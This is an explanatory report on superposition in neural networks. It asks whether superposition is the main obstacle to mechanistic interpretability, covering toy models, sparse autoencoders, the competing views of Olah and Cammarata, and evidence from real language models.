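# Whether superposition is the main obstacle to mechanistic interpretability, and whether it is now an engineering problem

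## What is superposition, and what does calling it an engineering problem claim?

Superposition is the hypothesis that a neural network represents more separate properties of its input than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap. The hypothesis matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into parts and steps that a person can understand and test. In 2022 superposition looked like the most likely reason the attempt might fail. In October 2023 Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at the AI company Anthropic, called it "primarily an engineering problem". Three years later Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had never been the main reason networks are hard to interpret. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and had helped Olah find the early evidence for superposition.

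In 2021, before this dispute, Elhage and colleagues compared the aim of mechanistic interpretability to a programmer turning "complicated binaries into human-readable source code" (quoted by the LessWrong writer testingthewaters in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026). They hoped this work would explain the safety problems of existing models and perhaps let people anticipate those of future models.

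### Neurons, features and directions

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat a list of *d* activations as a vector, with a length and a direction in *d*-dimensional space. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP layers process each position separately through a wide layer of hidden units. In a transformer, "neuron" means one of these units.

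A neuron computes one number from the residual stream, its activation *a*, and adds *a* times a fixed vector *w* back to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). In many current models *a* can be negative as well as positive, so the same neuron adds a multiple of *w* on some inputs and subtracts one on others. Researchers often describe the positive and negative sides separately, as neuron poles.

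The arithmetic does not reveal what a neuron is for. Interpretability needs units that mean something, and the field calls them features: properties of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the fact that a text is in Korean. The common assumption is that each feature has its own direction. If feature *i* has direction *v*ᵢ (a vector of length one) and strength *f*ᵢ on some input, the activations *x* are roughly a sum:

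*x* ≈ *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*v*ₘ

A neural network would be easiest to read if each neuron represented one feature, but some neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

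Superposition offers an explanation. Suppose that the number of features, *m*, is larger than the number of dimensions, *d*. At most *d* directions can all be perpendicular to one another, so some must overlap, and anyone who tries to read feature *j* by projecting the activations onto its direction gets the right answer plus an error:

*v*ⱼ · *x* = *f*ⱼ + Σ *f*ᵢ (*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ), summed over all *i* other than *j*

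The sum on the right is interference. A small example shows why it might be tolerable. Three features can be represented by directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the product of any two directions is −½. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative readings to zero recovers the correct values exactly. If the first two are present together, each reads only ½, half its true strength. This packing is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. A space with thousands of dimensions has far more room than a plane because it holds a great many directions that are almost perpendicular. Small networks that Anthropic trained in 2022 did learn overlapping arrangements.

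If many features share few neurons, each neuron must take part in several features and will look polysemantic. But a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition, and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen. The simplest is a rotation, such as when two neurons represent two features along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and a change of axes separates them perfectly. A neuron can also be polysemantic because the network encodes a feature as something other than a direction, or because it composes a representation without using features in this sense. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one theory of why it occurs. Much of the disagreement since 2023 is about how strongly the observation supports the theory.

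The standard tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, is a candidate feature, so the dictionary is an estimate of the directions *v*ᵢ in the sum above.

### The statements of 2023

In October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken, Templeton, Batson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model. In a thread on 5 October, Olah wrote that superposition had been his main worry about the field, and that it was now "primarily an engineering problem". Anthropic's announcement of the paper similarly concluded that "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science." It described the next challenge as scaling the method from a small model to frontier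 models many times larger.

Olah hedged his statement with "primarily", and the company hedged its own with "we feel". Olah's remark is about superposition, whereas the announcement is about interpreting large language models in general. The announcement follows from Olah's remark only if superposition was the main obstacle to interpreting them.

Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes what the engineering consisted of. One task was to shuffle the activations used to train a sparse autoencoder, which picks up spurious patterns if it receives them in their original order. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the interpretability team had 100 billion data points of a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes. At first every job read the entire dataset and wrote out its own share of the shuffled result, which took hours and later days. The replacement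 works in passes. Each job reads one slice of the data, shuffles it and splits it into a hundred files. The first files from all the jobs make up the first hundredth of the final order, the second files make up the second hundredth, and so on, so each hundredth can then be shuffled separately. With 100 gigabytes of memory per job, two passes can shuffle 10 terabytes and three can shuffle a petabyte. A second task was to find, for each of millions of features, the tokens in a 100-million-token dataset that activate it most strongly, along with a random sample of other tokens that activate it, so that people could inspect the feature's whole range.

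Shuffling is purely an engineering problem, since each further pass makes it possible to shuffle a hundred times more data, and adding a pass takes no new ideas. Better data handling cannot settle whether a sparse autoencoder's errors can be reduced as easily. By June 2024 Anthropic was also making a more modest claim, that engineering would be "one of the major bottlenecks" and that research and engineering were "inseparable". The team was advertising for at least five senior engineers at the time, which may have influenced its emphasis on engineering.

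### Two claims in one slogan

Calling superposition the main obstacle implies that removing it would solve most of the problem of reverse-engineering a network, and that the other obstacles are smaller. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists three observations that drove researchers away from studying neurons: neurons fire on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from one layer to the next, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Superposition is most directly relevant to the first. Even a perfect dictionary for one layer would not by itself show how that layer relates to the next.

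Calling something an engineering problem means claiming that a known method works, that its errors fall predictably with effort, and that no new concept is needed. The problem can still be very hard and very expensive. This claim is separate from the claim that superposition is the main obstacle to mechanistic interpretability. Superposition might be the main obstacle and have no known solution, or it might have a routine solution that helps little because the main difficulty is something else.

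Neither Olah nor Anthropic spelled out what would have to be true for both claims to hold. The five conditions below are this report's own analysis, based on the two meanings, and each can fail.

1. Superposition occurs in real models and explains why they are hard to read. This fails if neurons look unreadable for another reason, such as poor tools or a badly designed network.
2. The methods that undo superposition improve with scale. A larger dictionary and more computing power should leave a smaller error, at a rate that researchers can forecast. This fails if the error levels off, or if the part that remains contains what matters most.
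3. The methods recover the network's own units. A dictionary could rebuild activations accurately out of entries that play no part in how the network works.
4. The recovered units explain computation. A list of features records what a network represents at one point, while source code also contains the steps that lead from one point to the next.
5. The result is useful. People should be able to predict, detect or change a model's behavior better with it than with cheaper methods that skip the reverse-engineering.

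Whether superposition is now an engineering problem depends on whether the methods for separating features scale and whether they recover real units. Whether it is the main obstacle depends on whether it is what makes models hard to read, and whether explanations and practical uses follow once it is gone. If sparse autoencoders separated every feature perfectly and researchers still could not say how a model reaches its answers, Olah's statement about superposition would still be true, but the company's broader statement would be false.

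### Three positions

In 2023, Olah held that superposition had been the barrier and that researchers now had a solution in principle. On this view, the right units to study are features, which lie in overlapping directions, rather than neurons. Sparse autoencoders can separate these features, and the remaining work is to do for a frontier model what Anthropic had done for a tiny one. Olah was judging the risk of a dead end, and nobody at Anthropic claimed to have interpreted a large model already. He has also expressed doubt. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that perhaps "a large fraction of the neural network universe is effectively unobservable dark matter". If he is right, larger autoencoders alone may never reveal it.

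Critics of sparse autoencoders can accept that features overlap but deny that anyone has untangled them. Some think the problem is unsolved, because different dictionaries for the same model contain different features, latents that seem to have a clear meaning turn out to be vague on closer inspection, and simpler methods generally do as well at practical jobs such as lie detection. Others think the problem is wrongly framed, because a feature need not be a single direction. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects cases where a network represents the days of the week or the months of the year as a loop, and the years of history as a smooth curve. Researchers call these structures feature manifolds. A dictionary of separate directions can cover a loop only piece by piece, and a bigger dictionary may just cut it into smaller pieces. If manifolds are common, it is wrong to call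 the problem engineering, because the field lacks a concept as well as computing power.

Cammarata argues that superposition was never the main cause of polysemantic neurons. He now attributes those in the early models to "several ordinary, mostly fixable issues", including weak tools and architectural faults. He attributes most of the rest to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows from one meaning into related ones during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In his preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job. He concludes that researchers can study neurons and their connections directly, without first training a second network to untangle them. The last step of his argument, which *I Can See Everything* reproduces, is that this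 might be most of what interpretability needs. He labels that step "highly speculative" and the whole essay a working hypothesis.

Some other work supports his view. Months before his essay, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model as sparse autoencoders do. His colleagues followed with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tests three ways neurons could be intractable: they might rarely play an identifiable role, they might fire strongly on inputs that no short description covers, or they might be hard to describe precisely enough to predict. The paper defends neurons on all three counts but acknowledges that some are genuinely polysemantic.

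The objections to Cammarata are mostly about how much follows from the work. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, as *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) recounts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) makes that worry more concrete by measuring how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions nearly intact. Across four families of open models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them, and the largest Gemma 3 model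 needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even someone who could read every one of those neurons would still have to explain what they do together.

Part of the dispute is over how to define superposition. Cammarata argues against it as a principle of learning, which says that a network that runs out of neurons starts using the same ones for unrelated things that rarely occur together. The geometric definition, more features than dimensions, is weaker and can hold even if he is right. GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, and they all write into a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. Even if every neuron had its own single, clear meaning, the model would have far more meanings than dimensions, and their directions in the residual stream would have to overlap.

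## Why did superposition look like a fundamental barrier?

Overlapping directions matter much only if training often produces them and they hide something people need to know. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) addressed both points in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so they trained tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. They found superposition in these networks, and argued that if large models have it too, it is an obstacle to showing that a model will never do some harmful thing, which is the most ambitious use of interpretability.

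### The toy model

The network has to compress a long list of numbers into a short one and then recover the long one. The long list, *x*, contains the strengths of *m* features (the *f*ᵢ in the earlier formula). Each entry is zero with probability *S*, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The short list, *h*, has only *d* entries and represents the activations of a layer in a real network.

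1. The network computes *h* = *Wx*. Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction that represents feature *i*.
2. It then computes *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*). Multiplying *h* by *W*ᵀ projects it onto each feature's direction, the bias *b* shifts each reading by a constant, and the ReLU function turns negative readings into zero.
3. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the error *L* = Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)², summed over features and inputs. The importance *I*ᵢ, which the experimenters set, is the price of a mistake about feature *i*.

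For comparison, the team trained a version without the ReLU. It always kept the *d* most important features, in perpendicular directions, and dropped the others. The reason is visible in a formula that they adapted from earlier work on linear networks, in which the error behaves like

Σ *I*ᵢ(1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σ *I*ⱼ(*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ)², with the second sum over all pairs *i* ≠ *j*

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second grows with interference. Because it squares the overlaps, a negative overlap adds as much to the loss as a positive one of the same size, and representing more than *d* features never lowers the loss.

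The ReLU removes much of the interference between features. When only one feature is active, the ReLU erases negative overlaps, as in the earlier example of three directions in a plane. A slightly negative bias erases small positive overlaps as well. Most of the remaining interference comes from inputs on which several features are active at once, and these become rare as sparsity rises.

Elhage and colleagues saw this in a network that had two dimensions to represent five features of unequal importance. When every feature was always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

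The team gave a network two features and a single dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and the share of inputs on which each was active from 100% down to 1%. There are three natural arrangements: drop the second feature, drop the first, or store them in opposite directions, as +1 and −1. Suppose there is no bias and each feature is active with probability *p*. Dropping a second feature of importance *I* then gives an average loss of *Ip*/3. Storing the two in opposite directions causes errors only when both are active. Each reading is then wrong by the smaller of the two strengths, which gives an average loss of (1 + *I*)*p*²/6. Because this loss falls with *p*² and the loss from dropping a feature falls only with *p*, superposition gives the lower loss once features are rare enough. For *I* = 0.1, the two losses are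 equal at about *p* = 0.18.

The best arrangement switches where two arrangements have equal loss, so a feature can go from absent to fully represented without passing through intermediate stages. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly in a comment published with the paper and found that the weights shift smoothly across part of the boundary, so the change is less abrupt than a comparison of three fixed arrangements implies.

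With more features, the directions settled into regular shapes. In one experiment 400 equally important features competed for 30 dimensions, and the team measured what fraction of a dimension each one got:

*D*ᵢ = |*W*ᵢ|² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)², where *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ scaled to length one

A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and one that shares a dimension with a feature pointing the opposite way scores ½. The scores clustered at a handful of values, including ¾ (four features at the corners of a tetrahedron), ⅔ (a triangle), ½ (opposite pairs) and ⅖ (a pentagon). Interference acts like a repulsive force between feature directions, so the network in effect spreads points over a sphere. These shapes depend on the features being equal and independent. When the team made one feature of a pentagon rarer, the others moved toward it, and past a threshold the pentagon collapsed into two opposite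 pairs and the network dropped the rare feature. Features that tended to occur together ended up at right angles where there was room. The team thought some of this was "too elegant to be true" and probably peculiar to the toy model.

A further experiment suggested that networks can compute with features stored this way without unpacking them first, which made it less likely that interpretability researchers could simply copy an unpacking step. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute value of 100 features. The plain method takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons and still approximated the answers. The team therefore suggested that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much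 larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results of "Toy Models of Superposition", so the toy findings are solid. Redwood found that the boundaries between the phases look quite different with other activation functions. The paper called it "very unclear" how much carries over to full-size models.

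### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon shows both why superposition works and how it goes wrong. Number the features 1 to 5 in order around it, with directions of length one, 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 (the cosine of 72°), and non-neighbours by −0.81 (the cosine of 144°). Set the bias to −0.31, just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours. The network's output for three inputs, with every active feature at strength 1, is then:

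| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (non-neighbours) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single active feature comes through correctly, except that the bias takes 0.31 off its strength too. Trained networks make up for this by using longer directions. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of about −0.45, a lone feature at full strength gives an output of 1, but one below about 0.31 still disappears. Two neighbouring features that are active together also come through, because their overlap cancels the bias.

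The output is wrong when the two features present are not neighbours, such as features 1 and 3. Feature 1 contributes 1 to its own reading, but feature 3 subtracts 0.81 and the bias subtracts another 0.31. The total is below zero, so feature 1 is missing from the output, and feature 3 is missing for the same reason. Feature 2 is absent from the input, but it receives 0.31 from each of features 1 and 3, so it appears in the output at 0.31 after the bias is subtracted.

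A better method of reading *h* would not fix this. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points along feature 2, so when both are active at strength 1, the activations are identical to those for feature 2 alone at strength 0.62. A decoder can only choose the explanation with fewer active features, which is usually right if such combinations are rare.

Such coincidences are rare if the features are rare. Suppose each of the five is active 1% of the time, independently of the others. About 4.9% of inputs then contain at least one active feature, and about 2% of those contain two or more. Half of the possible pairs are neighbours, which don't cause the false reading, so it occurs in roughly 1% of non-empty inputs. If each feature is active 10% of the time, about 20% of non-empty inputs contain two or more. Training still produced the pentagon at that level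 in the paper's example, because dropping a feature would have increased the error more.

### How many directions fit

A pentagon holds two and a half features per dimension, but spaces with many dimensions can hold far more if the directions only need to be nearly perpendicular. The overlap between two random directions in *d* dimensions is a sum of *d* small terms. About half are negative, so they mostly cancel, and the overlap is typically around 1/√*d*. The chance that it exceeds some tolerance *ε* is at most 2·exp(−*dε*²/2), which shrinks exponentially as *d* grows. A set of *N* directions has about *N*²/2 pairs. If *N* is smaller than exp(*dε*²/4), the expected number of pairs above the tolerance is less than one, so some set of *N* directions has none. With a tolerance of 0.2, this guarantees about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, and doubling the dimensions to 2,000 squares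 that number to about 485 million.

Small overlaps add up when many features are active together, which lowers the number of features a network can use. Elhage and colleagues borrowed a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a few measurements. To recover *m* features of which at most *k* are active at a time, the number of dimensions *d* must be at least proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*). If *k* stays fixed, *m* can grow exponentially with *d*. But if each feature is active a fixed fraction *p* of the time, *k* grows with *m*, and *m* can grow only in proportion to *d*. The ratio of features to dimensions is then limited to 1/(*p* log(1/*p*)) times an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, the limit is about 22 for features active 1% of the time and about 145 for those active 0.1% of the time. The possible extent of superposition therefore depends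 mainly on how rarely features are active.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) has since proved that superposition is the better strategy in almost the same toy model. Its version drops the bias and replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, which turns an overlap of 0.1 into 0.001. When features are very rare, perpendicular storage reduces the error by an amount proportional to *pd*, and the best overlapping arrangement reduces it by an amount proportional to *pd*³, so the advantage of overlapping grows as *d*². The proof establishes this rate only when *p* is below about 1/*d*³, or one in a million for *d* = 100. For more common features, the paper's upper and lower bounds do not meet.

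Near-perpendicular directions are not a strict requirement either. *Alternative Models of Superposition* describes networks that fit dozens of features into two dimensions, without a ReLU, when the training error counts only the active features. This is a lenient test because it does not penalize the network for reporting absent features, which is the error that the pentagon arrangement produces. Still, the result shows that how many features a space can hold depends on which errors the network can tolerate.

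Superposition makes a network hard to read one neuron at a time. If feature 1 of the pentagon lies along the first coordinate of *h*, that coordinate carries all five features, with weights 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A value of 0.31 could come from feature 2 or feature 5 at full strength, or from feature 1 at about a third of full strength. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a person would need to know a feature's whole direction to read it, and there are exponentially many directions to try. Researchers could find perpendicular directions one by one, removing each as they go, but removing a direction that overlaps with others also removes part of those others. The weights become unreadable too, because each one connects two neurons that both take part in many features.

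The pentagon is a worst case in one respect, because the coordinates of *h* pass through no activation function, so nothing favours one set of axes over another. When the team added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which makes it more like an MLP layer, many neurons represented exactly one feature, and polysemantic neurons became more common only as sparsity increased. In the absolute-value network, many neurons combined a primary feature with a large weight and a few secondary features with small weights. Someone who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would describe the primary feature well but miss the secondary ones.

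### Why a safety claim needs a complete list

Testing a model shows only how it behaves on the inputs someone tried. In a February 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that safety researchers would most like to be able to claim that in every possible situation "the model will never deliberately do X". His best guess at how to support that claim was to check all of the model's features instead of all possible inputs. There are too many inputs to check, but if every computation in the model is made of features, someone with a complete list of them could confirm that none takes part in deliberately doing X.

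If a network has no superposition and its features line up with its neurons, a list of its neurons is also a list of its features. With superposition, a feature may be a direction in activation space that nobody has examined. It might be inactive on almost every input but completely change the model's behavior on the few where it is active. Elhage and colleagues defined a "solution to superposition" as any method that makes it possible to list all the features. They regard this as equivalent to unfolding the activations into those of the imagined larger network. That network would supply the list, and with the list, compressed sensing could determine, with high probability, which features are active on a given input.

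This argument made superposition look like a barrier to safety rather than a nuisance, but it has several weak points. The first is that it takes unreadable neurons as a sign of superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be unreadable for other reasons.

A list of features is also not enough to establish the safety claim, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. A model that understands the world has to represent deception, for example to follow a detective story, so its list will contain features for deceptive behavior. The useful claim would be that those features play no part in certain circuits, and supporting it requires an account of the computation as well as the list.

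A claim that a model never does something is only as strong as its coverage of the rarest features, which a sample of text is likely to miss. Olah guessed that his own name might appear once in a hundred million tokens, or once in a billion. At the lower rate, a sample of 100 million tokens has less than a one in ten chance of containing it. Any sample would miss a feature that responds to a situation the model has not yet encountered.

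Even a complete list of features would leave the interference between them. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 together produce a reading of feature 2, which you could not predict by inspecting the features one at a time. Unfolding that works with high probability is right about typical inputs, but a claim that a model will never do X must also hold for inputs chosen to break it. Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks by adding small amounts of many features at once, so that the interference added up on a single reading. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable. Elhage and colleagues did not claim that superposition explains such attacks on real models, for which there are other theories. Still, a guarantee based on a list of features would also need a limit on the total interference.

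The most basic assumption is that a model has a finite list of features to find. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first, any function of the input, allows far too many features. The second, a property that people can understand, leaves out whatever a model has discovered that people have not. They preferred the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular. Olah told his audience that he had no compelling definition. He wanted something like a fundamental unit of the network's computation and thought it productive to work toward a definition gradually. That is a reasonable way to do research, but a guarantee about all features requires a definition of a feature.

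A network may have no fundamental set of features. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) note that as a sparse autoencoder grows, a single "scientist" feature tends to split into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. If the features depend on the level of detail, each level has its own list and none is final. They propose an alternative based on renormalisation, the methods physicists use to describe a system at a chosen scale while ignoring finer detail. Instead of listing every feature, researchers would prove that whatever they left out could change some measure of behavior by no more than a fixed amount. If that is possible, a safety claim doesn't need a complete list. This is still a research proposal, and Greenspan and colleagues expect such bounds to hold first in toy models and under restricted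 conditions.

The list also depends on features being directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questioned this within two months of the toy-model paper. Elhage and colleagues had already considered that features might not be directions. For example, a network could pack two numbers between 0 and 1 into one by keeping only the first decimal place of one and writing the other's digits after it, so that 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.352. No direction corresponds to either number. They thought networks were unlikely to rely on such schemes, because each layer consists mostly of linear operations and can pick out a direction in a single step.

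An early test supported the hypothesis that features are directions. Researchers had trained a small transformer on the board game Othello and found that linear readouts could not recover which squares were black and which were white, although a more complex readout could. Olah suggested that the model might be using a different set of features that were linear. Neel Nanda then found them, as he reports in a comment published with the toy-model paper. The network represents each square as "my colour" or "opponent's colour", and changing the activations along those directions changed its moves accordingly. This confirmed a risky prediction of the hypothesis, though in a small network with an unusually tidy task.

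### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues proposed three strategies. They believed all three would work on their toy models, but all three seemed very difficult to them for a modern language model that had to remain competitive.

The first is to train models without superposition. In the toy model, adding a penalty proportional to the total size of the activations is enough, and it eliminates the less important features. This raises the model's error, and the increase could be large for a language model, because many of its features are rare and superposition may make it behave like a much larger model. However, *Toy Models of Superposition* questions whether the comparison should hold the number of neurons fixed, since the real constraint is computing power. Mixture-of-experts models already separate the two by running only some blocks of neurons on each input. If a network used computation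 only for the neurons that fire, splitting a polysemantic neuron into dedicated ones would require almost no extra computation. Other researchers soon trained toy networks without polysemantic neurons, with no apparent loss of performance in some settings.

The second strategy is to leave the model unchanged and find the features afterwards. This is a standard problem called dictionary learning, and the sparse autoencoder is one way to solve it. This strategy doesn't put the model's performance at risk, but nobody knows in advance how many features to look for, and with a real model there is no correct answer to check the result against. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried this strategy soon after the paper appeared. Their sparse autoencoder recovered features almost identical to the true ones on artificial data, but the results on a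 small language model were inconclusive, possibly because their autoencoders were too small or had not trained for long enough.

The third strategy is to reduce superposition during training, then decode what remains. Training settles on the amount of superposition that minimizes error, and small changes near a minimum have little effect, so reducing superposition slightly should barely increase the error. The phase changes gave a further reason for hope, since they suggest that superposition can vanish completely rather than only shrink. Even a badly performing model without superposition would be useful, because researchers would know its features and could check their methods against them.

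Olah gave his talk about eight months before *Towards Monosemanticity*. He named two obstacles to the safety claim he hoped for, superposition and the size of models, and said that he was "very worried about superposition" and "more optimistic about scalability". He already had ideas for dealing with size, such as using AI to automate the work and exploiting the way networks divide into modules, but these were hard to start on while the units themselves were hidden. He expected superposition to be much worse in language models than in vision models, because edges appear throughout ordinary images, while the name of a minor public figure almost never appears in text. He recommended superposition to his audience as a problem that had rich mathematics and needed little computing power, which describes a scientific problem and not yet an engineering one.

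Olah didn't think the barrier was impassable. He said interpretability could be "merely very hard", and compared it to reverse-engineering the Linux kernel without knowing anything about it. In the early layers of vision models, related features form groups, but researchers had not seen this in language models. Olah guessed that superposition was hiding such structure, and expected that undoing it would reveal how the whole network was organized.

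## Do real language models store more features than they have dimensions?

Language models almost certainly store more features than they have dimensions in the residual stream. The evidence that they also store more features than they have neurons is weaker, and much of it comes from the early layers of fairly small models. The residual stream and the neurons need separate answers because they differ in size and in what the network does there.

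### The residual stream and the neurons

Qwen3-32B, the open model that Cammarata audited, has a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, according to Alibaba's published configuration. Each of its 64 MLP layers has 25,600 neurons, five times as many. Together the layers write along about 1.6 million directions, or 320 for every dimension. As with GPT-2 XL, the residual stream must therefore be crowded even if every neuron has its own single meaning and there is no superposition among the neurons. The directions can't all be counted as separate features, because some neurons may do related jobs and write along similar directions. For the neurons within one layer to be crowded, that layer would have to detect more than 25,600 features.

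Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, use "representational superposition" for crowding in the residual stream, where the network has already computed a feature and only has to keep it until a later layer needs it. They also expect it in the vectors that attention layers use to decide what to move between positions. Crowding among neurons is "computational superposition", in which the network computes more features than it has neurons. This is harder to analyse because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to whatever mixture it receives. It also requires a wider network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a result that for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

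If only the residual stream is crowded, people could read each feature at the neuron that computes it, before its output mixes with everything else. This wouldn't work if the neurons are crowded too.

### The output vectors of tokens

The most direct evidence that language models store more features than they have dimensions comes from the output layer. A language model has an output vector for each of the more than fifty thousand tokens in its vocabulary. It scores each possible next token by projecting the final state of the residual stream, which has at most a few thousand dimensions, onto that token's vector. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treated tokens as features and studied how models represent them all in so few dimensions.

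They began with the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, changed so that some features occur more often than others. They also added a training term that pushes the length of each feature's vector either toward zero or toward one, which let them set the amount of superposition without changing the data. Two regimes appeared:

- Under weak superposition, a network with *m* dimensions represents only about the *m* most frequent features, and its error comes from the ones it drops. The error then depends on how common the dropped features are. If the *i*-th most frequent feature occurs in proportion to 1/*i*^α, with α above 1, the error falls roughly as 1/*m*^(α−1). If the frequencies follow some other pattern, the error need not follow a power law at all.
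- Under strong superposition, every feature has a vector and the error comes from overlaps. With 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, the error fell roughly as 1/*m* for three quite different frequency patterns. The fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. Only when a few features were much more common than the rest (α above about 1.5) did the error fall faster.

The 1/*m* is the mean squared overlap between two random vectors of length one in *m* dimensions. If we rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the overlap is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's *m* coordinates add up to 1, and every direction is equally likely, so each square averages 1/*m*. This matches the typical overlap of about 1/√*m* mentioned earlier, which is 1/64 for *m* = 4,096. A false reading is proportional to the overlap, and its squared error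 is proportional to the squared overlap, so doubling the width halves the mean squared error from interference.

Arranging the vectors carefully can't make the average overlap much smaller than it is for random vectors. For *n* vectors of length one, the mean squared overlap is at least (*n* − *m*)/(*m*(*n* − 1)). With 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is 92% of 1/*m*, the average for random vectors. Careful arrangement mainly reduces the largest overlap. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner note that the largest overlap among random vectors is around √(log *m*/*m*), whereas the best constructions keep every overlap within a constant multiple of 1/√*m*.

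Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Even the shortest output vectors had lengths clearly above zero, so none of the models had dropped any tokens. The mean squared overlap between the vectors fell roughly as 1/*m*. The researchers call these data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them, though The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes the match as exact.

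They fitted the models' prediction error on four text datasets as a term proportional to 1/*m*^*a* plus a separate constant for each combination of model family and dataset. The constant accounts for the error that remains because text is not perfectly predictable. The fitted exponent *a* was 0.91 ± 0.04, and they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. Both are close to 1, the value expected under strong superposition.

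The finding that every token has a vector is solid, and it shows that this one matrix stores more features than it has dimensions. With so many more tokens than dimensions, the vectors must overlap unless the model leaves most tokens unrepresented. Toy networks do sometimes leave features unrepresented. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), narrow networks gave some features substantial vectors and shrank others almost to nothing, even though all the features were statistically alike. Only wider networks represented every feature.

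Random vectors also obey the 1/*m* law, so it shows that the output vectors are not badly clumped but little about whether training arranged them well. Some of the overlap is probably useful. For example, "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", so a model benefits from giving them similar vectors.

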